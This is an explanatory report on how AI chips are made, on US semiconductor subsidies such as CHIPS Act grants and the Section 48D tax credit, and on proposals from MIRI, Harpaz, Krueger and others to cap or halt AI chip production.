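# Semiconductor subsidies and proposals to cap AI chip output

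## How AI chips are made, and what subsidies and caps act on

A semiconductor subsidy is public money that helps a company build or equip a chip factory, through a grant, loan, tax credit or purchase of shares. The United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and China all pay such subsidies, for reasons that include industrial competition, military supply and the fear that a crisis in East Asia would leave other countries short of chips. AI chips are chips used to train and run AI models. An output cap would limit the number of these chips, or the amount of AI computing power, that companies produce in a given period, possibly to zero. Some AI safety researchers and campaigners want a cap because the most capable AI systems depend on very large numbers of these chips, and because chips are physical objects that can be counted. No cap is in force, and no major government has adopted one as policy.

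Whether subsidizing semiconductors conflicts with capping AI chip output depends on what the subsidy pays for and what the cap would limit. Both depend on how the chips are made.

### From a design to a running server

All chips go through roughly the same stages, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). A chip factory, or fab, builds transistors and other tiny components on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, tests them, and packages each one so that it can connect to a device. An AI chip also needs a large amount of very fast memory right beside the processor, and a demanding kind of packaging to join the two.

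The first step in making an AI chip is design, and Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Google, Amazon and AMD are the other large American designers, and Huawei is the main Chinese one. The four American firms send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, which for AI chips is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by the industry analysts Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), lists Samsung and Intel as TSMC's only competitors at that level. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on the wafer.

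Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process. The labels do not measure every feature of the chip (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). "Leading edge" means the most advanced processes in volume production at a given time, so the processes it covers change. TSMC's 2-nanometre process is now in production and growing fast, and the company plans volume production of the next generation in 2028. Older processes are called mature nodes, though the industry often puts a "current generation" between the two. TSMC counted processes at 7 nanometres and below as advanced in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its mature lines make image sensors and chips for cars and industry. Governments subsidise mature fabs too, but these matter much less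 to an AI chip cap, because the main AI chips are made on 3- to 5-nanometre lines. Mature fabs may still matter indirectly, because the Congressional Research Service suggests that one can help prepare for an advanced fab. It gives the example of Kumamoto in Japan, where TSMC is building a leading-edge fab next to a mature one.

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up 63% of what the four American designers spent on components, and processor dies only 13–14%. HBM also takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, Chiam and colleagues estimate. The HBM market is concentrated even by the standards of this industry. Nvidia certified three suppliers for its newest generation in June 2026, but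 early estimates in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* put SK Hynix's share of the orders at about 60–70%.

Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). TSMC also does most of this work, although it has outsourced some to firms such as ASE and Amkor. Intel has a rival method that Google and Amazon have begun to use.

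In the last step, firms such as Taiwan's Hon Hai, better known as Foxconn, assemble the chips into servers with ordinary processors, more memory and networking equipment. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the fab makes the processor die about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Installation in a data centre has often taken up to three months more. A cap that stopped new wafers today would therefore leave roughly half a year's worth of chips still to be finished or installed, unless it also covered unfinished chips.

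### One fab, phones or AI chips

A leading-edge fab can make many different chips. The customer's design reaches the production line as a set of masks, plates whose patterns the printing machines project onto the wafer. Designs that share a process use the same machines and chemicals, and most of the same skills. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have made the main processors for Apple's iPhones and Mac computers since 2023, and also make phone chips for Qualcomm and MediaTek. In 2026 the leading AI chip families, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, moved onto the same lines.

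Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers would start 437,000 wafers on the 3-nanometre process in 2026. If TSMC gave 5% of these to AI chips instead, it could make about 0.1 million more Rubin chips or 0.3 million more of Google's TPU v7. With 25%, it could make about 0.7 million or 1.5 million more. They note that the extra processors would be useless without extra HBM and packaging.

The shift toward AI is already large. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American designers used only about 12% of the world's wafers from 3- to 5-nanometre processes, although they took most of the HBM and advanced packaging. Chiam and colleagues put AI's share of 3-nanometre output at just under 60% for 2026 and model 86% for 2027. These later figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 estimate because they cover a single process and include the networking chips and ordinary processors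 that go into AI servers. TSMC's revenue has shifted in the same direction. Smartphones brought in 46% of it in 2020 and 29% in 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. For the third quarter of 2026, Nordqvist gives 21% for smartphones and 68% for high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other products.

Even the boundaries between processes are flexible. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that it was converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, and that its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines could share capacity. An inspector would therefore learn little about how many AI chips a fab could make from knowing what it was built for. Finished AI chips are easier to distinguish from phone processors, which have no stacks of HBM beside them.

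### Stock, output and capacity

The stock, output and capacity of AI chips are easy to confuse. The stock is all working AI chips. Output is the number of chips the industry adds to the stock in a period, usually a year. Capacity is how much the factories could make, which for a fab is measured in wafers per month.

Analysts often measure the stock and output of AI chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One TPU v7 counts as about 2.3. A fixed cap on the number of chips would therefore allow more computing power as designs improved, unlike a cap set in H100-equivalents. The measure is based on chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

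Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were running, and the rest were waiting to be installed. The stock had tripled within the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new.

A cap on output limits how many new chips are made but does not take away chips that people already have. On these figures, if a cap had frozen output at its 2025 level from the start of 2026, the stock would still have grown to about 33 million by the end of the year, compared with 60 million if it had tripled again. A cap of zero would have left the stock at 20 million. After that, the stock would shrink only as chips wore out, over several years. Epoch AI ignores such retirements in its totals because they are small compared with growth, but without new chips they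 would be the main cause of change in the stock.

Capacity sets the ceiling on output, and for AI chips the ceiling has several parts. If *L*, *M* and *P* are the logic wafers, the HBM and the packaging that AI chips can get in a year, and *l*, *m* and *p* are the amounts that one chip needs, then the number of chips *N* obeys

*N* ≤ min(*L*/*l*, *M*/*m*, *P*/*p*).

The scarcest input limits how many AI chips can be made, and that input keeps changing. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and HBM after that. TSMC responded quickly to the packaging shortage, raising its CoWoS capacity from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues regarded 3-nanometre wafers as one of the tightest constraints, if not the tightest, while TechSoda still pointed to HBM in the middle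 of the year. The disagreement matters for subsidies because funding a new logic fab raises AI chip output only if logic wafers are the bottleneck.

New capacity takes a long time to build. TSMC cannot start more 3-nanometre wafers because it has run out of cleanroom space for more machines, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for two years. In the meantime, it can get more out of its existing lines. They expect effective use of the 3-nanometre lines to pass 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because rated capacity is an estimate that a fab's owner can slightly exceed with effort. TSMC says an entirely new process takes five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production.

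### What each policy changes

Subsidies support manufacturing capacity. The main American programme funds the "construction, expansion, or modernization" of fabs, in wording quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and pays companies as they reach project milestones. The American tax credit covers a share of capital expenses. Neither pays per chip, so a company could collect both for a leading-edge fab and then use it to make phone processors, AI chips, or whatever sells best when it opens.

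An output cap would act one step later, leaving the fab in place but restricting what it produces. If fabs could make more AI chips than the cap allowed, the excess capacity would be overbuild, which their owners would have to leave idle or use for other products.

A limit on training acts later still, on how people use the chips they have. The size of a training run, in total arithmetic operations (FLOP), is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the fraction of that speed the software achieves, and the running time. An output cap affects only the number of chips, and only by limiting new ones. A developer with a fixed number of chips could still train a larger model by running them for longer or by moving chips over from other work. There is room to do this, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably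 used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. However, a limit on use would involve relatively few owners, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### Why an export control is not a cap

Export controls, the existing policy most often mistaken for a cap, forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. They restrict who can receive chips but not how many the industry makes. *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that by March 2026 US officials had drafted a rule that would require companies to seek permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. Even if Washington used such a rule to refuse every foreign buyer, TSMC could still make as many chips as American customers would pay for.

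HBM is a fairly clean example of how export controls, unlike a cap, can redirect supply without reducing it. In December 2024 Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers, and new US controls then nearly closed that market. The four American designers increased their orders, and Epoch AI found that they were taking nearly all of the supply by the second half of 2025. Micron, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, put the whole HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

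That result depended on buyers waiting for every stack. If demand were slack, closing a market would mean lost sales and probably lower output. Even in the present shortage, access to a market seems to have had a small effect on production. After news that the United States would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Nvidia went to Amkor to package extra chips for those orders. Controls on chipmaking machines, by contrast, do limit capacity, but only in the country that cannot buy the machines.

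### The conflict and the two questions

Governments are paying to expand chipmaking capacity, and a cap would keep the output of AI chips below what that capacity allows. The two policies are logically compatible, because a country can have many fabs and make few AI chips in them. But someone has to pay for the unused capacity or find other work for it, and it remains available to anyone who later wants to use it.

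Can a government subsidize chip production and cap AI chip output at the same time, and on what terms? If a cap took effect and then broke down, or its members abandoned it, what could the owners of surplus fabs do with them, and how soon?

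## What proposals to cap AI chip output would restrict

Whether a government can subsidise fabs and cap AI chips at the same time depends partly on the type of cap. Of the published proposals, the most detailed would let fabs keep making AI chips under inspection, while the most drastic would close the fabs.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence. The draft defines this as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of member states, and each could veto its decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI posted a closely related draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their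 2025 book.

The agreement would mainly limit training. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, and inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP. To make this enforceable, each member would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into data centres declared to the coalition. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half of peak speed, so it would exempt smaller clusters.

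The draft would let members make as many AI chips as they could sell, provided that inspectors could follow the chips from the factory to a declared data centre. If Anyone Builds It suggests that inspectors start with the plants that make HBM and processor dies, then watch packaging, testing and server assembly. The draft does not cap output because Yudkowsky and Soares think the chips would do a lot of good running existing AI services.

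One provision could still reduce output without a formal cap. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off until they can. Buyers who expected this to happen often would pay little for new chips, so fabs would make fewer.

MIRI's proposal would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than AI chips. Sales of AI chips to other members would carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not, and members could sell neither to countries outside the agreement. The notes on If Anyone Builds It explain that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. Yudkowsky and Soares particularly fear that a country might join, build up a supply chain while a member, and then withdraw.

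A government that subsidises a leading-edge fab is building part of such a supply chain, whether or not it intends to withdraw. Under the draft, it could still pay for the building, but it might not be able to buy the machines. The draft's definition of equipment covers lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and advanced packaging tools that can be used to produce AI chips. Phone processors need most of the same tools, so the coalition would presumably have to approve these purchases even for a fab that supplied only phone makers. If the Netherlands joined, ASML could not sell an extreme ultraviolet machine at all to a fab outside the agreement.

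As a fallback, MIRI says members could ban the production of new AI chips altogether if monitoring them and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. This would be an output cap of zero, and it would forgo any benefits the new chips might have brought. It would still require inspections to confirm that each fab had closed or was making only other products. A new fab could open under the ban, but it could make only permitted chips, such as phone processors.

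### Limits on fabrication research

Governments subsidise chip research as well as factories, and the research subsidies conflict more directly with MIRI's draft treaty. Article VIII of the draft, in *If Anyone Builds It*, restricts research into "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. A division of the treaty organisation would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, while members would have to prevent banned research and could not fund it or assist it in any other way.

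Suppose a member government is funding work on a new manufacturing process. If the division put this work in the banned class, the government would have to end its grants, and the companies would have to stop even if they were willing to fund it themselves. In the controlled class, the grants could continue, but the division, which would include representatives from both the United States and China, could review the results. Chipmakers guard their process recipes closely, so some might prefer to drop the work.

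It is unclear how much research the article would cover. "AI-relevant" could describe almost any research on leading-edge manufacturing, because a better process usually improves AI chips as well as phone processors. MIRI's November version is narrower than the one on the website, restricting only research that would materially advance the world toward superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. A foundry could argue that a better process for phone chips does neither. But MIRI's reasons for the article suggest a broad reading. More efficient chips use less power for the same work, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide, and new manufacturing methods might let someone produce chips that inspectors did not know about.

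Under a strict reading of Article VIII, a freeze on process research would keep existing leading-edge fabs at the leading edge for as long as the agreement held. Normally, newer processes overtake such a fab within a few years, and its owner has to keep spending to catch up. Any excess capacity would also keep its value, including to a government that later withdrew from the agreement. Fabs planned around a process still in development would lose out, because they might never receive it.

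### Proposals to stop production

In early 2026, Itay Knaan Harpaz, a software executive, argued for a complete halt to the production and sale of AI chips "destined for datacenter training clusters". Governments would enforce this hardware moratorium through export controls on extreme ultraviolet machines and agreements on chip fabrication.

The proposal's wording is too narrow. Many AI chips can both train and run models, and the manufacturer cannot know which a customer will do or whether that use will later change. To work, the halt would have to cover nearly all AI chips for data centres. Harpaz seems to accept this, since the expected costs include disruption to weather modelling, medical imaging and scientific computing, and total trillions of dollars.

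Harpaz's two means of enforcement, export controls and agreements on fabrication, would affect new and old fabs differently. Export controls would stop a new leading-edge fab from opening, even one meant only for phone chips, because it could not get the extreme ultraviolet machines it needs. A fab that already had its machines could keep running, and only the agreements would stop it from making AI chips. Export controls alone would therefore block much of what subsidies now pay for but barely affect current output.

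Harpaz and MIRI disagree about what inspectors can check. MIRI believes inspectors can find out how owners use their chips, at least if the chips are in known places. When a reader asked how hard it would be to hide training spread over many sites, Harpaz replied that limits on software or computing power probably could not be verified at all, and that this was the reason to target hardware. On this view, a data centre is easy to hide, but a leading-edge fab is not, because it costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build. If Harpaz is right, MIRI's main scheme fails, leaving only its fallback.

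David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, would go further and "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain," an idea he dates to 2023. Governments would get rid of existing advanced AI chips and the fabs that make them, possibly by buying out the owners. They would then check on one another and try to keep anyone from starting again. The plan also covers suppliers such as ASML and the German company Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines.

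Krueger's plan is hard to reconcile with subsidies for leading-edge fabs, since a government would be paying to build fabs it had agreed to dismantle. It is unclear how advanced a process he would allow. One reader asked whether he meant to close TSMC entirely, since he seemed to expect companies to keep making phones and laptops. Krueger argues that consumers could give up a decade of progress in AI hardware and lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much lately. Taken literally, this would close the newest fabs and spare many mature ones.

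The strongest reason to prefer Krueger's plan to MIRI's is that it would lengthen breakout time, the time a party would need to reach a prohibited capability after it stops complying. MIRI concedes that existing chips may make this time too short. If countries decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving other countries far longer to intervene. MIRI still wants to keep the chips because it expects tracking to work and does not want to lose the benefits of the AI that people already use.

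### Stopping data centres instead

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill for a moratorium on building data centres in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* recounts that Sanders had earlier called for a halt until democracy could "catch up" with the technology. His reasons mostly differ from those of MIRI and Krueger. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he wrote about the loss of tens of millions of jobs, the growing power of a few billionaires, and teenagers who turn to AI companions.

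A moratorium on building data centres would not restrict fabs. A subsidised fab in the United States could open on schedule and make AI chips for customers abroad, or for existing data centres that were replacing older chips. Output would fall only if these buyers could not make up for the lost American demand. Chips might also add to the backlog that was waiting for installation at the end of 2025, and they would increase the computing power available as soon as Congress lifted the moratorium.

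Critics object to the halt because it would apply in only one country. Liccardo (2026), in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, argued that slowing down would let China write the rules for the next century. Liccardo is a Democratic congressman, so the objection does not come only from Trump's side. The Washington Examiner also warned of damage to national security and the economy. An international cap on chips is less open to this criticism, provided that China joins and complies.

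### The argument for acting on production

If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* treats chip production, chip use and algorithms as separate levers. The argument for using the first of them can be put as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and nobody knows how close to it developers can safely go.
2. Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train more capable AI.
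3. Only a few companies can make these chips, and a country that wanted to replicate the supply chain would probably need more than a decade.
4. Inspectors can tell AI chips from other chips, so fabs can keep making the others.
5. Controls on how people use chips, or on research into algorithms, are not enough by themselves.
6. Governments should therefore limit or stop the production of AI chips.

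The first premise is part of a much larger dispute, and anyone who rejects it has little reason to want a cap. The third is well supported at present because the supply chain depends on TSMC and ASML. It is also the premise that subsidies are most likely to weaken, since governments pay for fabs partly to reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan.

Current AI chips can be distinguished from other chips by their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. But MIRI admits that there is no sharp line, so its draft applies to the total computing power of a cluster, whatever kind of chip it contains. A cap on output would need a definition that could be applied to chips as they leave the factory, and designers would have a strong incentive to make chips that fell just outside it.

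The main difficulty for the second premise is that a halt to production would not affect existing chips. Under the assumptions MIRI uses for its cluster of 16, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours and could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days. By Epoch AI's estimate, the world's chip stock at the end of 2025 was two hundred times that of this data centre.

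Harpaz answers that a moratorium is meant to prevent the next generation of training runs. It would do so only to the extent that those runs need more chips than developers can assemble from the existing stock. MIRI proposes finding and monitoring existing chips too, because it holds that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Large data centres are fairly easy to find. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that even a hidden site with its own diesel generators would need about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day to run 200,000 advanced chips. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably locate sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is still far above its threshold of 16.

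Better algorithms would also limit what a cap could achieve. MIRI uses an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If both trends continued, effective computing power would grow ninefold each year, and a complete halt to new chips would reduce this to threefold. Progress that would have taken two years would then take four.

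This calculation is rough. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage might slow them down and make the halt more effective than calculated. But progress can come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. *If Anyone Builds It* warned in 2025 that control would become especially difficult once AI systems could automate parts of AI research, which they now do.

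MIRI's proposal would restrict research on algorithms as well as chips. Harpaz's moratorium would not, and Harpaz considers the worry that algorithmic improvements would accumulate during the halt and that developers would use them all at once when it ended. Harpaz proposes letting chip production resume in small steps. This could work if governments ended the moratorium deliberately, but it would offer no protection if the moratorium collapsed.

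The fifth premise looks stronger than it did when MIRI wrote its draft. MIRI focused on training because it judged that running the models of August 2025 could do little to bring about superintelligence. It added that this might change with later models, and that inspectors would find it much harder to tell dangerous uses of a running model from harmless ones. Models now contribute to AI research, so a limit on training misses part of what MIRI feared. A limit on the number of chips restricts all uses, which supports capping output but also hinders harmless uses more. The same argument applies equally to limiting chips that already exist.

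### Where governments stand

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the proposal. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’ if AI slowdown doesn’t go*, reported that Krueger welcomed such calls but thought the plans too weak, and that he asked for an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Companies could slow development without making or buying fewer chips, so supporting a slowdown does not necessarily mean supporting a cap on chip output.

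President Trump has rejected a slowdown. He later called for unrestricted development of AI and described its critics as "sick", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece by an opponent. Krueger regards the United States as the main obstacle to an agreement, because it leads in AI and is racing hard to stay ahead. MIRI acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for its proposed agreement did not exist, and suggested that governments begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would commit them to much less.

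Harpaz is more hopeful about China than most advocates of a faster American programme. China introduced binding rules on generative AI in August 2023, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo study session that warned of "unprecedented" risks. Harpaz also argues that a mutual freeze would suit China because its AI chips are two or three generations behind, and a freeze would keep the gap from widening. But it would also keep China from closing the gap, which is the purpose of its chip subsidies. The rules and the study session are evidence that Chinese leaders worry about AI, but only weak evidence that they would accept a limit on chips.

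Any agreement on production would also need the participation of Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its manufacturing and whose status China disputes. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. MIRI proposes that Taiwan open its chip factories to inspectors on similar terms.

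## How the United States pays for new chip factories

Proposals for a cap have had no visible effect on American chip policy. Since 2022 the US government has paid companies to build more chip factories at home, through grants, loans and a tax credit. In 2025 it also took shares in Intel, and it has threatened tariffs to push foreign chipmakers to build in the United States.

### What Congress wanted

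The United States' share of the world's chip fabrication capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to industry figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. In 2021 members of Congress worried that the country was losing ground to China, that it made too few chips for its own security, and that imports had proved unreliable during the pandemic. The CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, provided $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States and created a tax credit for the same purpose.

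Congress directed the Secretary of Commerce to favour projects that would address "gaps and vulnerabilities in the domestic supply chain". It also wanted a secure supply of chips for national security, manufacturing, critical infrastructure and technology leadership. Congress did not mention AI in these priorities. The Act's guardrails limit how far recipients may expand chipmaking in China and other countries of concern, but the Act does not limit how many AI chips they make in the United States.

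Some supporters of the CHIPS Act now present it as an AI policy. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, led the 2020 bill behind the programme with Mark Warner, a Democrat. Cornyn (2026), in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China*, argued that whoever can make AI chips quickly and at a reasonable price will dominate AI, and called the Act's funding "fortuitous". Congress passed the Act a few months before ChatGPT appeared. A cap on AI chips would be compatible with the Act's text but would defeat the purpose Cornyn now gives for the Act.

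### Grants and loans

A company that wanted a grant applied to the Commerce Department in 2023 or 2024 and had to show that it could finance and build its project. If officials thought an award reasonably likely, they signed a preliminary memorandum with the company. They then examined its plans in detail and negotiated a final contract, with milestones for each project. The company spends its own money first, and the department reimburses part of it when the company reaches a milestone. Recipients of more than $150 million must share profits with the government if a project earns well above their projections.

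By the end of January 2025 the department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects and lent two of the companies another $5.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that about 59% of the award money was for leading-edge logic chips, which include the processors in phones and AI servers, and about 20% for leading-edge memory. Another 10% was for older processes. Twelve more companies had signed preliminary memoranda worth about $1.6 billion in total, but still had no final award in June 2026. The Act provided money only through fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, although companies expect to finish the last of the funded projects in 2033.

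Six of the recipients matter most for AI chips. The sums below combine grants and loans and come from the Congressional Research Service. The descriptions draw partly on *CHIPS Program Office Awards*, a list kept by NIST, the agency that runs the programme.

| Company | Maximum award | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion, including about $5 billion in loans | Three leading-edge logic fabs in Phoenix, Arizona |
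| Intel | $7.9 billion | Logic fabs in Arizona and Ohio, process development in Oregon, advanced packaging in New Mexico |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | Leading-edge memory |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Fabs in Austin and Taylor, Texas |
| SK Hynix | $1.0 billion | A plant for AI memory in West Lafayette, Indiana |
| Amkor | $0.4 billion | A packaging plant in Peoria, Arizona |

These six account for about 88% of all the grants and loans, and they cover logic, memory and packaging. Packaging gets about $0.9 billion, from Amkor's award and the $500 million for Intel's plant in New Mexico, while TSMC alone gets more than ten times as much for logic. If packaging or HBM were limiting AI chip output when the new fabs opened, the extra logic wafers would go into other products.

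Intel's award also includes $1.86 billion for its research centre in Oregon, where it develops new manufacturing processes. Under Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty, the government might have to stop funding the Oregon centre while continuing to fund the Arizona fabs.

President Trump has left the awards in place but demanded better terms. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that "4% or less" of a project's cost was a more appropriate share for the government to pay. TSMC kept its $6.6 billion grant and met this standard by raising its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion, which reduced the grant's share of the total from about 10% to 4%. Micron also increased its commitment and received $275 million more. Samsung did not announce a change, and its grant still covered 12.8% of a planned $37 billion.

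A grant covering 4% of the cost does not lead a company to spend $165 billion, but the grants seem to have had some influence on the earlier plans. In a 2026 working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, Erten and colleagues found that chip companies began hiring in expectation of public money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the Act.

### The stake in Intel

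In August 2025 the government agreed to turn $8.9 billion of Intel's grants into a purchase of 9.9% of the company, enough to make the government its largest shareholder. Of that money, $5.7 billion would come from Intel's award for commercial fabs and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a separate military programme for making sensitive chips.

The agreement removed the milestones that Intel's original contract required it to reach before it was paid. The government would instead pay the $5.7 billion "as promptly as practicable". The Secure Enclave money kept its own conditions. The government therefore gave up some of its power to make Intel build particular fabs on time, and gained an interest in Intel's profits.

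The government did keep one means of influence over the factories. It may buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to discourage a sale of that business. Like the grants, the deal does not restrict what the factories make.

The arrangement may not last or extend to every company that receives an award. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a future administration could void it. GlobalFoundries, which makes chips on older processes, said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it in return for its award. In January 2026, the Commerce Department offered the mining company USA Rare Earth $277 million and a loan of up to $1.3 billion from CHIPS Act funds in return for shares.

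### The Section 48D credit

The tax credit has attracted less attention than the grants but may well be worth more. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called it the more important part of the CHIPS Act. The grants come out of a fixed sum, but the cost of the credit depends on how much companies build.

A company earns the tax credit on property that is integral to a chip factory or to a plant that makes chipmaking equipment. The rate was 25% for property that entered service from 2023, and Congress raised it to 35% for property that enters service after 2025, as Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. A company does not need to owe that much tax to benefit, because it can choose to receive the credit as a payment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor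 Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress*.

A company that spends $20 billion on eligible property for a fab opening in 2028 would receive a 35% credit, or $7 billion, which is more than TSMC's entire grant. At the old rate, it would have received $5 billion. The credit is the same whether the fab makes phone processors, AI chips or both. If $100 billion of TSMC's planned $165 billion qualified at the current rate, TSMC would receive $35 billion, more than the Commerce Department has granted to all 19 companies.

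The credit also affects how a company would respond to the prospect of a cap. If we ignore the delay before the credit is paid, our imaginary fab costs its owner $13 billion instead of $20 billion. To justify building it, the company therefore needs to expect profits worth at least $13 billion today, rather than $20 billion. If the company expects $21 billion but fears that a cap will remove a third, leaving $14 billion, it would build the fab only with the credit. A subsidy of this size can therefore keep companies building fabs that they expect to leave partly idle.

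The credit is also in tension with MIRI's proposed limits on sales of chipmaking equipment, because plants that make this equipment get the same 35% as fabs.

### Whether to extend the credit

Under current law, a company must begin construction by 31 December 2026 to get the credit. It can finish later, so a fab begun this month and opened in 2030 would still qualify.

On 19 November 2026 Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced S.5809, a bill to extend the deadline by five years. Samsung's main American factories are in Texas, and TSMC's are in Arizona. By 27 November the bill had gone no further than the Senate Finance Committee, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, had called for an extension in August. The main obstacle may be time, because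 any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one.

Chip companies argue that the deadline is too short. SEMI (2026), a trade association for chipmakers and their suppliers, points out that it takes years to choose a site, obtain permits, raise money and build. It projects that annual spending on American fabs and packaging plants could more than triple, from $24 billion in 2025 to $81 billion by 2030, but says this depends on a predictable tax incentive. Other countries also offer incentives.

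Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, has also argued for a long extension, to 2032. He says companies deciding on new fabs need lasting support more than a high rate for a short time, and points to flat-panel displays as a warning. In 2004 China made almost none of the world's panels. By 2024, after heavy state funding, it had 72% of the market for liquid-crystal displays, and Samsung and LG had left that market.

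The display example is good evidence that subsidies can move an industry from one country to another, but weaker evidence that American fabs need a 35% credit. 박 reports that companies have announced more than $825 billion of private investment in American chip projects since the Act, but some of this would have happened anyway, particularly while AI companies are buying every chip they can get. Whether the credit adds fabs or only moves them also matters for a worldwide cap, because a fab that TSMC builds in Arizona instead of Taiwan does not increase the number of AI chips the world can make.

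Some opponents of the extension object to subsidising AI companies. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls the credit a data centre subsidy and argues that the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising the AI buildout is to let Section 48D expire on schedule.

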